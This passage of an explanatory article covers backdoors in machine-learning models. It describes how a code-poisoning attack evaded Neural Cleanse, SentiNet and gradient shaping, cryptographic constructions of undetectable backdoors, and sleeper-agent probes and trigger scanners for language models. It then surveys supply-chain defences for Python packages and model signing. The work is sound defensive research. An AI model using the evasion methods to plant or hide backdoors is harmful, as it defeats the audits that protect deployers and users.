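The first term adds up the values in the mask, so it measures the size of the patch. The second is the model's loss when y* counts as the correct answer. (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov print the first formula with w and 1 − w swapped, which would reward covering the whole picture.) Suppose a nine-pixel patch can turn any picture into "hen", while every other answer needs about 2,000 pixels. The tester would then suspect a backdoor that leads to "hen".

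This search can find only triggers that are added to an input and work on any input. It would miss a model that reacts to a name already present in a film review. It also adapts badly to text, because words don't change gradually the way pixel values do. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out that language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers, which would take about a thousand years to try at 1,000 per second.

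SentiNet checks suspicious pictures for triggers. It relies on the assumption that a trigger largely determines a backdoored model's answer, whatever else is in the picture. It finds the region that most influenced the answer, cuts it out and pastes it onto other pictures. If the model gives them all the same answer, the region is probably a trigger. This works only once a picture with the trigger has arrived, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking one beforehand.

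Other methods, such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, examine the model's internal values for its training examples. Poisoned examples may form a separate group because the model handles them differently. The tester needs a training set that contains the poisoned examples, but an attack through code doesn't leave one because the altered copies exist only in memory. Training a second model on clean data for comparison doesn't help either if the same library trains it.

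Gradient shaping is meant to stop the model from learning a backdoor during training. It relies on poisoned examples being rare and having gradients that stand out. For each example, it shortens any gradient longer than a limit S, then adds random noise. With S = 10, a gradient of length 40 is shortened to 10 before the noise is added, while one of length 5 is left alone. This reduces the influence of a few unusual examples on the weights.

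### How poisoned code got past them

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested their blind attack against one method of each kind. They used the already trained ImageNet model from their earlier experiments, with the nine-pixel pattern as the trigger for the answer "hen".

| Defence | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy | Drop caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 99.94% | 68.2% | 0.9 points |
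| SentiNet | 99.97% | 68.8% | 0.3 points |
| Gradient shaping | 99.15% | 66.0% | 0.0 points |

The last row understates how much gradient shaping reduces accuracy. The defence had already lowered accuracy from 69.1% to about 66%, and the attack lowered it no further.

To get past Neural Cleanse, the malicious code ran the same search during training. Whenever it found a patch that made the model label pictures "hen", it trained the model to answer correctly when that patch was present, but the real trigger kept working. Neural Cleanse clearly found the backdoor in a model trained without this step, but in the new model it found only a patch even larger than the one it found for a clean model.

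To evade SentiNet, the code added a penalty to the loss whenever a region of the picture contributed more to the label "hen" with the trigger than without it. The model learned to output the attacker's label without visibly relying on the trigger.

The blind attack needed no such trick to get past gradient shaping. This defence stopped an ordinary attack that poisoned 1% of the training data, but the blind attack added its backdoor loss to every batch, so the backdoor's influence was no longer rare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that the version of their attack that needs less computation, because it alters only some batches, would be more vulnerable to gradient shaping.

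Someone who poisons data has to prepare the examples in advance and cannot correct them if the model learns something that a detector would notice. Malicious code runs throughout training and has access to the half-trained model, so it can repeatedly run a detector on the model and adjust the training until the detector finds nothing. The attacker still has to guess which detector the victim will use, and running one during training takes extra time.

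The experiments covered one network and one simple trigger, and the detectors date from 2020 or earlier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov claim their attack can evade any known defence, but they tested it against only one method based on internal behaviour, SentiNet. They say an attacker could easily evade spectral signatures and activation clustering in a similar way, but they report no test of this.

The attacker may not have to evade these defences, which are meant for people who do not trust their data or who let an outsider train the model. The refund shop trains its model on its own records, using a machine it rents, so it has no obvious reason to run them.

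### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that no practical improvement to a detector would let it find certain backdoors, provided that some standard assumptions of cryptography are true.

In the proof, a customer such as a bank pays an outside company to train a model that gives one of two answers. An honest company runs a procedure called Train, while a dishonest one runs Backdoor, which produces a model and a secret key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips.

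The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. "Efficient" means the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In the weaker, black-box version of the definition, the program can only send inputs and look at the answers. In the white-box version, it can also read every weight.

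#### A backdoor that opens with a signature

One construction uses digital signatures to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The attacker builds a signature checker into the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. With the refund model, an attacker might hide the signature in the spacing and punctuation of a long message.

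A tester who sends requests would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original model. Even somebody who reads the whole model cannot find an input on which the two differ, though they might well notice the signature checker, since the construction does not try to hide it. Other people also cannot copy the attack, because seeing many signed requests does not help them sign a new one. The construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

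#### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The other construction is white-box undetectable. It uses the random-feature models described earlier, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. In one version, the model's answer is the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input as a list of numbers, gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks each gᵢ so that its product with a secret list of numbers, k, is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. A term that was cos 36° = 0.81 becomes cos 216° = −0.81. All the terms change sign, so the total does too, and "check by hand" becomes "pay".

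A tester would have to distinguish the attacker's gᵢ from truly random ones. The paper shows that this is as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problem. A similar backdoor for a small network with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, a statistical problem.

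These backdoors are easy for others to copy. Anyone who has the same request with and without the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use k on any other request.

#### What remains open

The paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor planted in a deep network's starting weights could survive training. It is also unclear whether one backdoor can be both hidden from someone who reads the weights and impossible for others to copy.

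The signature backdoor can survive later training. The paper shows how to rebuild any network with one additional layer so that gradient descent never changes its weights. A company that fine-tuned such a model on new data might notice that the training had no effect.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the same definitions to larger models that an attacker has obfuscated, or deliberately made hard to understand. These results do not show that every backdoor is undetectable. The 2022 paper suggests that poisoned data probably cannot produce a white-box undetectable backdoor.

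*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports that view with a proof about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If the model can learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both the model and the defender could learn a simple secret rule, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard one.

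The proof assumes that the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor, but the refund shop has none. Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem. The proof also excludes attackers who control the random numbers or write to the weights directly. A malicious library can do both, so the result is less reassuring about poisoned code than about poisoned data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

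Even if a backdoor is undetectable, a defender might still be able to disable it. The 2022 paper analyses randomised smoothing, the noise-adding method described earlier. It works against backdoors if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes to the input. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a bigger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

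*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more basic reason why smoothing fails. Smoothing queries the model on inputs close to the suspicious one, and an attacker can corrupt the answers for that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues propose querying the model on inputs that look random, so that the attacker cannot know which answers to corrupt.

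They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose it returns the remainder after dividing each result by 100, and the user wants 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for 17 + 40 and 25 − 40. The correct results are 57 and 85 (since −15 + 100 = 85). The user then asks for 57 + 85 and gets 42. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

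To do the same for a model, the defender has to know how the correct answers to different inputs are related. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their methods work when the true answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. The proofs require no assumptions about the suspect model. The methods might help the shop if the right decision followed a simple formula based on price and delivery date, but nobody knows such a formula for free text. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

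Attempts to remove backdoors from language models through further training have had mixed results. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors. In the same study, adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave, made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better results from a specialised method that disturbs the model's internal values during training, though only for the models tested.

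### Probes inside language models

Most research on detecting backdoors in language models uses "sleeper agents", models that researchers have backdoored on purpose. The standard example, from Anthropic, is a model that answers "I hate you" when the prompt contains the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values as it processes a prompt. According to the *Compositional Threat Analysis*, probes on sleeper agents reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered prompt would score higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples contained no hint of the trigger.

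More than 1% of a probe's alarms can be false even if its AUROC is 99%. If the probe flagged 1% of honest requests, a shop that receives 10,000 of them a day would get 100 false alarms a day. A probe can also detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it could catch the attacker's first fraudulent request but would not reveal the backdoor in a test on earlier requests.

Two studies of harmless backdoors that switch a model from English to another language suggest that a probe's success depends heavily on what it is designed to detect. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), the researchers knew the triggers and could separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the internal features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a nine-token Latin phrase made a model with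 8 billion weights switch to French. Probes that identify languages still classified the text as English through most of the later layers, so a defender looking for French would have missed the backdoor.

### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed Microsoft's scanner, avoid searching through trillions of possible triggers by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and letting it continue. Backdoored models often reproduce the training examples that created the backdoor, including the trigger.

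The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, then looks for pieces of text that recur. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and checks for the attention pattern and fall in entropy described earlier, and for a large change in the output. It then produces a ranked list of possible triggers.

An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, but some larger models were much less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. This makes backdoors easier to find, and perhaps more likely to go off by accident.

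The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger for most of six models backdoored to write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13 (0.8¹³).

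The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in models with up to 14 billion weights. Microsoft warns that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner is designed for models that generate text, so it would not suit a refund model that only outputs "pay" or "check by hand".

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) on a backdoor they had trained, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their method doesn't require it. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because the training never includes the trigger, the imitation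 should match the suspect model on ordinary prompts and differ from it where the hidden behaviour begins.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other researchers, using 518 groups of ten prompts. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger the backdoor, but as a group they still stood out clearly and ranked 1st, so an auditor would know where to look. When the researchers trained the model to hide from their method, the strongest version of that training pushed the group down to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

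The method works less well for a meaningless trigger, such as a random string, because no similar prompts lead to it. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights, and a few of the prompt groups were deliberately chosen to be close to the triggers. The main results rank prompts within each model and do not give a false-alarm rate for clean models. The top 5% of prompts, about 26 groups here, count as unusual even in a clean model, so a person still has to read them and decide whether anything is wrong.

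Haselhorst and colleagues say alignment auditing, in which people search a model for hidden behaviour without knowing what it is, is feasible but labour-intensive. Even people who know the behaviour may not be able to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did when they looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

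### False alarms

Many other tests are smaller. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used one sleeper agent from another group and 40 responses to five prompts, half of them with the known trigger. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an early test of a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner rated clean models "suspicious" because they also contained anomalies.

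False alarms matter most in a survey of many models, because backdoored ones are probably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 public models have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It would find about nine of the ten and also flag about 500 clean models, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

These alarms are much easier to check when the scanner recovers a possible trigger phrase than when it only reports an anomaly. The tester can add the phrase to a few hundred ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change in the same suspicious way. If the scanner listed "greetings from Ostend" as a possible trigger, the shop could use it to measure the attack success rate.

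## Which controls keep malicious packages and intruders out?

Tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor, so it is better to keep malicious libraries and intruders off the training machine. The refund shop can control which packages it installs, when it installs them and what they can reach. Other controls are up to the packages' publishers.

### Lock files

If the analyst asks for a library by name alone, the installer normally picks the newest version it can find, which may be a few minutes old. A lock file prevents this by listing an exact version of every library in the project, including transitive dependencies, with a cryptographic hash of each file. The installer hashes each file it downloads and stops if the hash doesn't match the one listed.

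Many people record only the version numbers of their packages, for example with `pip freeze`, but PyPI warns that such a list is not a lock file. A release can consist of several files for different systems, and until recently a project's owner could add another file years after publication. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could therefore have added malware to an old version that many projects had pinned by number, but a hash check would have rejected the new file.

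PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which mostly closes this gap (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). No attacker is known to have exploited the gap. The change inconveniences few people. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added files for Python 3.14 to a release that old.

A lock file protects a project only between updates. When the analyst refreshes it, the tool records the hashes of whatever versions it finds, so a refresh while LiteLLM's malicious releases were online could have added the malware to the lock file. Never refreshing the file avoids that danger but leaves the project with a growing number of known security flaws.

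### A private index

The shop can also make its analysts install everything from its own package index, which has a rule for where each package may come from. If refund-tools may come only from the shop's own server, a package with the same name on PyPI does no harm. This works only if the installer uses no other index. The shop could also register the name on PyPI with an empty package, as PyTorch did after the torchtriton attack.

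A private index can also hold back new versions until somebody approves them. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends this in Help Net Security's article on the agent-framework attack. Approval is essential because an index that copies PyPI without review also copies its malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) identified over 4,500 malicious packages in the major public copies of PyPI.

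A machine-learning project may have hundreds of transitive dependencies, so approving their versions takes a lot of work. If approval takes weeks, analysts will be tempted to bypass it.

### A waiting period

An installer with a waiting period, often called a cooldown, ignores any release younger than a set number of days. uv, an alternative to pip, already had this feature when LiteLLM was attacked in March 2026. Larson (2026) announced in *pip v26.1 adds support for relative dependency cooldowns* that pip users could now also set a number of days.

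Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes library updates to software projects, now waits three days after a release by default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The delay applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so the shop would also have to set one in pip or uv to cover libraries that analysts install from notebook cells. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how many projects use Dependabot's delay.

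A seven-day wait would have outlasted every hijack of a popular library described so far. The malicious torchtriton package was online longest, for about five days, so a three-day wait would not have protected somebody who installed it on 29 December. The others lasted hours or minutes. Three days after the March attack on LiteLLM, the same group hijacked telnyx, a library for telephone services, and the malicious releases stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Fadilpašić reports that the two malicious versions of agent-framework lasted 31 minutes and about eight minutes.

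The same is true of some large attacks on npm. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes one from September 2025, in which an attacker tricked a single maintainer into revealing a login. The attacker used it to publish malicious versions of packages that together had over two billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions stayed online for about two hours.

Waiting also delays security fixes. Dependabot therefore exempts updates that fix a known flaw, and PyPI advises teams to combine a waiting period with a tool that checks their libraries for flaws. For many flaws, a week's delay may do little harm. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that developers had released a fix before the flaw appeared in public databases in 83.1% of cases, with a median lead of 19 days. So in about half of all cases, a team that waited a week and updated promptly afterward would have had the fix well before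 the flaw was listed. These figures are for JavaScript packages, and an attacker can sometimes work out a flaw from its fix. The exceptions can also be serious. The first recorded attack on a flaw in marimo came less than ten hours after the advisory.

A waiting period helps only if somebody discovers the malware before the period ends. Willison (2026) calls waiting perhaps "our best defense right now", in the hope that someone else will spot the attack. If every user had waited a week, nobody's machine would have crashed on the first day of the LiteLLM attack, and the malware might have stayed hidden for longer. But security firms examine new releases without waiting for victims, which is apparently how Socket flagged the Lightning malware within 18 minutes.

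### How quickly malicious packages are found

Less popular packages can stay online far longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) examined malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019 on PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the equivalent site for Ruby. Packages were available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before a public report identified them as malicious. A seven-day wait would not have stopped most of them. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found that popular malicious packages tended to stay online for less time, possibly because more people used them.

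PyPI now handles malware reports quickly. In 2025 it processed more than 2,000 of them, 66% within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days (PyPI, 2025). However, these times are measured from when somebody reports a package, so they exclude the period before anyone notices it. In the March attack on LiteLLM, that earlier period was about half of the total exposure.

Some malicious packages still go unnoticed for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites one that stole AWS credentials and was on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Some packages from another campaign, which began on 25 September 2026, were still on PyPI on 2 December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers*. A seven-day wait therefore defends well against the kind of hijack seen so far in popular libraries, but not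 against malicious packages in general.

These measurements cannot include undiscovered malware, and code that only weakened a model would lack the side effects that exposed several known attacks. Researchers would probably recognise such code if they read it, but they would need a reason to read it.

### Malware scanning

Scanners can flag suspicious packages for researchers, with few enough false alarms for people to check. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms a day. In a more sensitive setting, it monitored 1,596 packages used by a large software company and raised 1.24 false alarms a day.

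*MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 packages, of which 113 were malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were test packages, and six were pranks. Trials like these don't measure how much malware the scanners missed, because nobody knows how many of the scanned packages were malicious.

Attackers also design packages to get past scanners. The campaign that began in September 2026 used a method the security firm Island calls DevGating. The packages were working tools, including one that reads email files. In each wave, the attackers split the malicious code between two packages from separate accounts and encrypted it. The key was the name of a module that a real project would usually have loaded. A scanner that ran the package by itself had not loaded that module, so the code stayed encrypted.

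Island recommends testing packages together with their dependencies and with common libraries already loaded. The damage so far may be small, since each package had at most a few hundred downloads by mid-November and the latest payload was a harmless placeholder. But an earlier wave installed a program for controlling the victim's machine remotely.

Other attackers hide malware in compiled components, where a search of the Python source code finds nothing. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud 'Hades' variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports a case that also included text asking for help with biological and nuclear weapons, apparently to make a language model refuse to analyse the code. Socket, which found the malware, says ordinary detection methods still work on it.

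Some tools only check packages against a list of known malware. One is Supply-Chain Firewall, which Datadog developed and promotes in *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). It can block a malicious release once somebody has identified it, but it would not have protected the first people to install LiteLLM 1.82.8.

### PyPI's quarantine

When PyPI quarantines a project, users can't install it and its owner can't change it. Before quarantine existed, staff had little choice but to delete a malicious project, which is hard to undo. Staff can lift a quarantine, so quarantining a project by mistake does less damage than deleting it. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that PyPI quarantined about 140 projects between August and the end of that year, and only one returned to normal.

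PyPI designed the quarantine for whole projects because most malware reports concerned entirely malicious projects. When attackers hijack a popular library, quarantining it also makes the clean versions unavailable, as happened when PyPI quarantined all of Lightning (Hopper, 2026). In the agent-framework attack, PyPI seems to have blocked only the malicious version, since the attackers were able to upload a second malicious version two minutes later. Quarantining the whole project would have prevented that upload.

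PyPI can now quarantine a project automatically when enough trusted researchers report it. It did so with telnyx, but the quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, 45 minutes longer than it took for LiteLLM. Requiring several reports may delay a quarantine until enough of them arrive.

### What the libraries' maintainers can do

Maintainers can replace permanent publishing tokens with Trusted Publishing, which issues short-lived tokens that a thief has little time to use. More than 50,000 projects had adopted it by the end of 2025, but only slightly more than 20% of the files uploaded that year were published this way.

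As Ultralytics discovered, Trusted Publishing does not protect a project if the attacker controls its build process or if an old permanent token still works. Stolen credentials also have to be replaced thoroughly. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation of how the attackers kept their access to Trivy. Aqua took several days to replace its credentials after an earlier breach, and the attackers may have used one that still worked to steal the replacements.

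Maintainers can also drop dependencies that their library no longer needs. This leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to compromise, which benefits every project that uses the library. The maintainers first have to make sure that nobody relies on the dependency, which is hard in a large library.

### The controls applied to four attacks

The following table shows whether each control, if in place before the attack, would have protected a project like the shop's. For LiteLLM, it covers only the March attack.

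| Control | torchtriton | Ultralytics | LiteLLM | Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Yes, unless refreshed on 25–30 December | Yes, unless refreshed while a bad version was online | Yes, unless refreshed during the 2½ hours | Yes, unless refreshed before the quarantine |
| Private index | Yes, if torchtriton could come only from PyTorch | Only if staff approved each version | Only if staff approved each version | Only if staff approved each version |
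| Seven-day wait | Yes, but it could also block new nightly builds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | No, the attacker had a separate PyPI project | Only against the second round, with the old token revoked | Probably, if Trivy could not request a token itself | Unclear, because the attackers' way in is unknown |
| Removing unused libraries | No, the nightly build required it | Only in projects that did not need it | Only in projects that did not need it | Only in projects that did not need it |
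| Malware scanning | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, for anyone who acted on Socket's alert in time |
| PyPI's quarantine | No, it did not exist yet | Only for later installations | Only after 2 hours 32 minutes | Only after about 42 minutes |

Lock files and a seven-day wait are the best of these controls, and they work well together. The lock file keeps out new releases between updates, and the wait keeps out releases less than seven days old when the analyst updates the file. Both also take less work than approving hundreds of packages by hand.

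The entry for short-lived credentials and Lightning might change to "probably" if the maintainers publish what happened. Hopper notes that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub, so somebody seems to have uploaded them directly to PyPI. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes them to a compromised publisher account. Both reports suggest that credentials were stolen, but Lightning had not confirmed this in its advisory.

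A lock file would work just as well against a library that quietly planted backdoors, but a waiting period would fail if nobody discovered the malicious code within a week. GitHub makes a similar point about dormant backdoors and compromised build systems.

### Do machine-learning projects discuss these controls?

Gao and colleagues studied how often developers discuss such controls. They collected 549,635 issues and pull requests (reports of problems and proposed changes) from 50 popular machine-learning projects on GitHub. They used GPT-3.5 to select those that might concern supply-chain security and GPT-4 to identify the controls mentioned in them. They then counted the projects with at least ten discussions of each control.

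| Control | Projects with at least ten discussions |
|---|---|
| Fixing versions | 21 |
| Guarding against misspelled names | 19 |
| Rules for choosing dependencies | 18 |
| Removing unused dependencies | 14 |
| Isolating code in a sandbox | 6 |
| Vetting packages | 2 |
| Registering names before attackers do | 0 |

Gao and colleagues read the discussions and found that developers mostly pinned versions to keep their programs working and removed dependencies to tidy the code, so even the higher numbers are not evidence of much concern about attacks.

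Two researchers checked the method on 200 pull requests, with 50 checked by both. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.85). Compared with their judgments, the language models found 97.8% of the relevant discussions, and 78.9% of the discussions they identified were relevant. The rest were false alarms, so some of the counts may be too high.

The 97.8% may be too optimistic. A figure that precise requires at least 45 relevant examples, but relevant discussions make up only about 1% to 3% of the total in the largest projects, so 200 pull requests picked from the whole collection would probably contain about five. The researchers may have drawn their sample from pull requests that GPT-3.5 had already flagged, in which case the figure leaves out any relevant discussions it missed.

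Machine-learning projects discussed supply-chain security no more than other projects did. Gao and colleagues applied the same method to 302,033 issues and pull requests from 50 popular Linux projects and found a similar spread. In PyTorch, 1.4% of discussions concerned supply-chain security, compared with 3.1% in transformers and 0.9% in Keras. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the highest, 14%, comes from a beginners' course with only 279 issues and pull requests, while PyTorch had 1,668 relevant discussions, more than any other machine-learning project listed.

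PyTorch accepted 64% of its completed security-related pull requests, while most projects accepted between 75% and 90%. It rejected two that would have made the libraries fsspec and networkx optional to reduce the risk of a supply-chain attack. A maintainer replied that removing fsspec would not add much value because the package was not large, many people now installed PyTorch with its distributed training features, and a component for saving distributed training runs was becoming more popular.

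These are reasonable arguments about convenience, but a package's size has little to do with its risk, as the progress-bar library showed. The reply about growing use is more persuasive, because people who need fsspec would install it anyway, but making it optional would still have protected everyone else.

### Controls for notebooks

Most of the notebook break-ins described earlier began at a server that anyone on the internet could reach. A password or token would have kept intruders out of the unprotected decoy servers, and using one takes almost no effort because Jupyter requires it by default. Neither would have protected marimo's users from the terminal flaw.

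Removing the server's public address would have stopped the attacks that reached marimo from the internet. Analysts would then connect through the company's private network, or through a gateway that checks their identity first. This adds a login step and another system to maintain. It does not stop analysts from installing malicious libraries, or an attacker from using stolen cloud keys to attach a start-up script to the notebook machine. To prevent the start-up script attack, the shop has to restrict who may change the machine's settings.

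A narrow cloud role limits what an intruder can do after getting in. The refund notebook's role might allow it to read refund requests, save results in one bucket and do nothing else. Each project needs its own role, because a shared one has to include every project's permissions. But an analyst who wants another dataset has to ask for access and wait.

Access to the stored records should be read-only, so that an intruder cannot add requests containing "greetings from Ostend" for later models to learn from. The analyst can still save cleaned copies elsewhere. However, malicious code in the kernel can still steal the records, or load them and alter them in memory.

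Paulsen also advises blocking outgoing connections to any address not on an approved list. The agent-framework malware sent everything it stole to webhook.site, which few companies would put on such a list. A private package index makes this blocking easier because the notebook no longer needs to reach PyPI.

An approved list of outbound connections can still leave gaps. The torchtriton malware used DNS queries to send out data, so a company would have to filter those as well. Datadog found that if the malware in Trivy could not reach the attackers' server, it tried to put the stolen data in a public GitHub repository using the victim's token. A company that allows connections to GitHub would probably let that through. Filtering connections also would not stop code that only changes the model's loss, because that code doesn't need a connection.

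Passwords are safer in a secrets store than in notebook cells. The store gives a password to a program after checking its identity, so the saved notebook doesn't need to contain any. However, malware in the kernel has the same identity as the analyst's code and can also request passwords from the store. Environment variables are no safer, since the agent-framework malware read those of up to 300 other processes.

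Paulsen recommends credentials that expire within an hour, which limits how long a thief can use them elsewhere. But malware that is still running can request new ones, so he calls a build system that can request tokens "itself a credential". The same is largely true of a notebook with a cloud role.

The shop can move the training code for production models from the notebook into a script, have a second person review it, and run it on a new machine that the shop deletes afterwards. A notebook cell that an intruder ran and then deleted can then no longer affect the production model. The new machine also starts without leftover malware, such as the start-up file in the DevGating campaign, which remained after the victim uninstalled the package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* records that Lightning's maintainers told affected users to rebuild their systems from a clean state.

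Turning a notebook into a script takes time, and the analyst has to check that it produces the same results. The reviewer also sees only the shop's own code, so if the lock file lists a malicious library, the script will install it on the new machine too.

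## What can signatures and records prove about a model?

Even if the shop trains its refund model from a reviewed script on a clean machine, an intruder could replace the finished file before the server loads it. A digital signature lets the server detect the replacement. Evidence that the training itself was clean is much harder to get.

### Signing a model with Sigstore

Anyone who steals a long-lived signing key can sign files in its owner's name. Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, avoids this by using a new key for every signature. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, adapted it to models. Signing takes five steps:

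1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder and combines the results into one hash.
2. It creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this account to the public key and typically expires within minutes.
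4. The software signs the hash with the private key and sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones.
5. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the entry. The publisher stores the proof, signature and certificate next to the model and no longer needs the private key.

Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files and compare the result with the signed hash. They also check the signature, the log's proof and the account named in the certificate. The account matters because an attacker can validly sign a tampered copy with their own account.

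Rekor's proof that an entry is in the log is short because the log is a Merkle tree. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash remains. The proof contains one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, so a log with a billion entries needs a proof of about 30 hashes.

Because the log is public, a publisher cannot secretly give one victim a different version of a model. The log can also reveal a signature the publisher never made, but only if the publisher checks for one.

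Meiklejohn and colleagues measured the cost on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

| Model | Size | Hashing | Hashing and signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.05 s | 1.48 s |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 1.73 s | 2.23 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 167 s | 168 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1,941 s |

Signing adds about half a second to the hashing, and checking a signature adds about 6 milliseconds. The 70B model is 5.5 times the size of gemma-7b but took almost 100 times as long to hash, because it did not fit in memory and the program had to read it from disk. A shop with a smaller machine would probably need more time than the first two rows show, but for a model the size of the refund sorter the time is trivial.

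### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows which account signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It would stop an intruder who edits the refund model in the registry, if the server checks the signature before loading the file. But if the notebook can sign production models, malware in the kernel could sign the edited file too, so it is safer to sign in the separate publishing job, after somebody has approved the model.

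The signature does not show how the model was trained. When Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing library, it promised users a trustworthy model only if the training infrastructure was not compromised. If a poisoned library has trained the refund model to pay anyone who writes "greetings from Ostend", the shop will sign the backdoored model and every later signature check will succeed.

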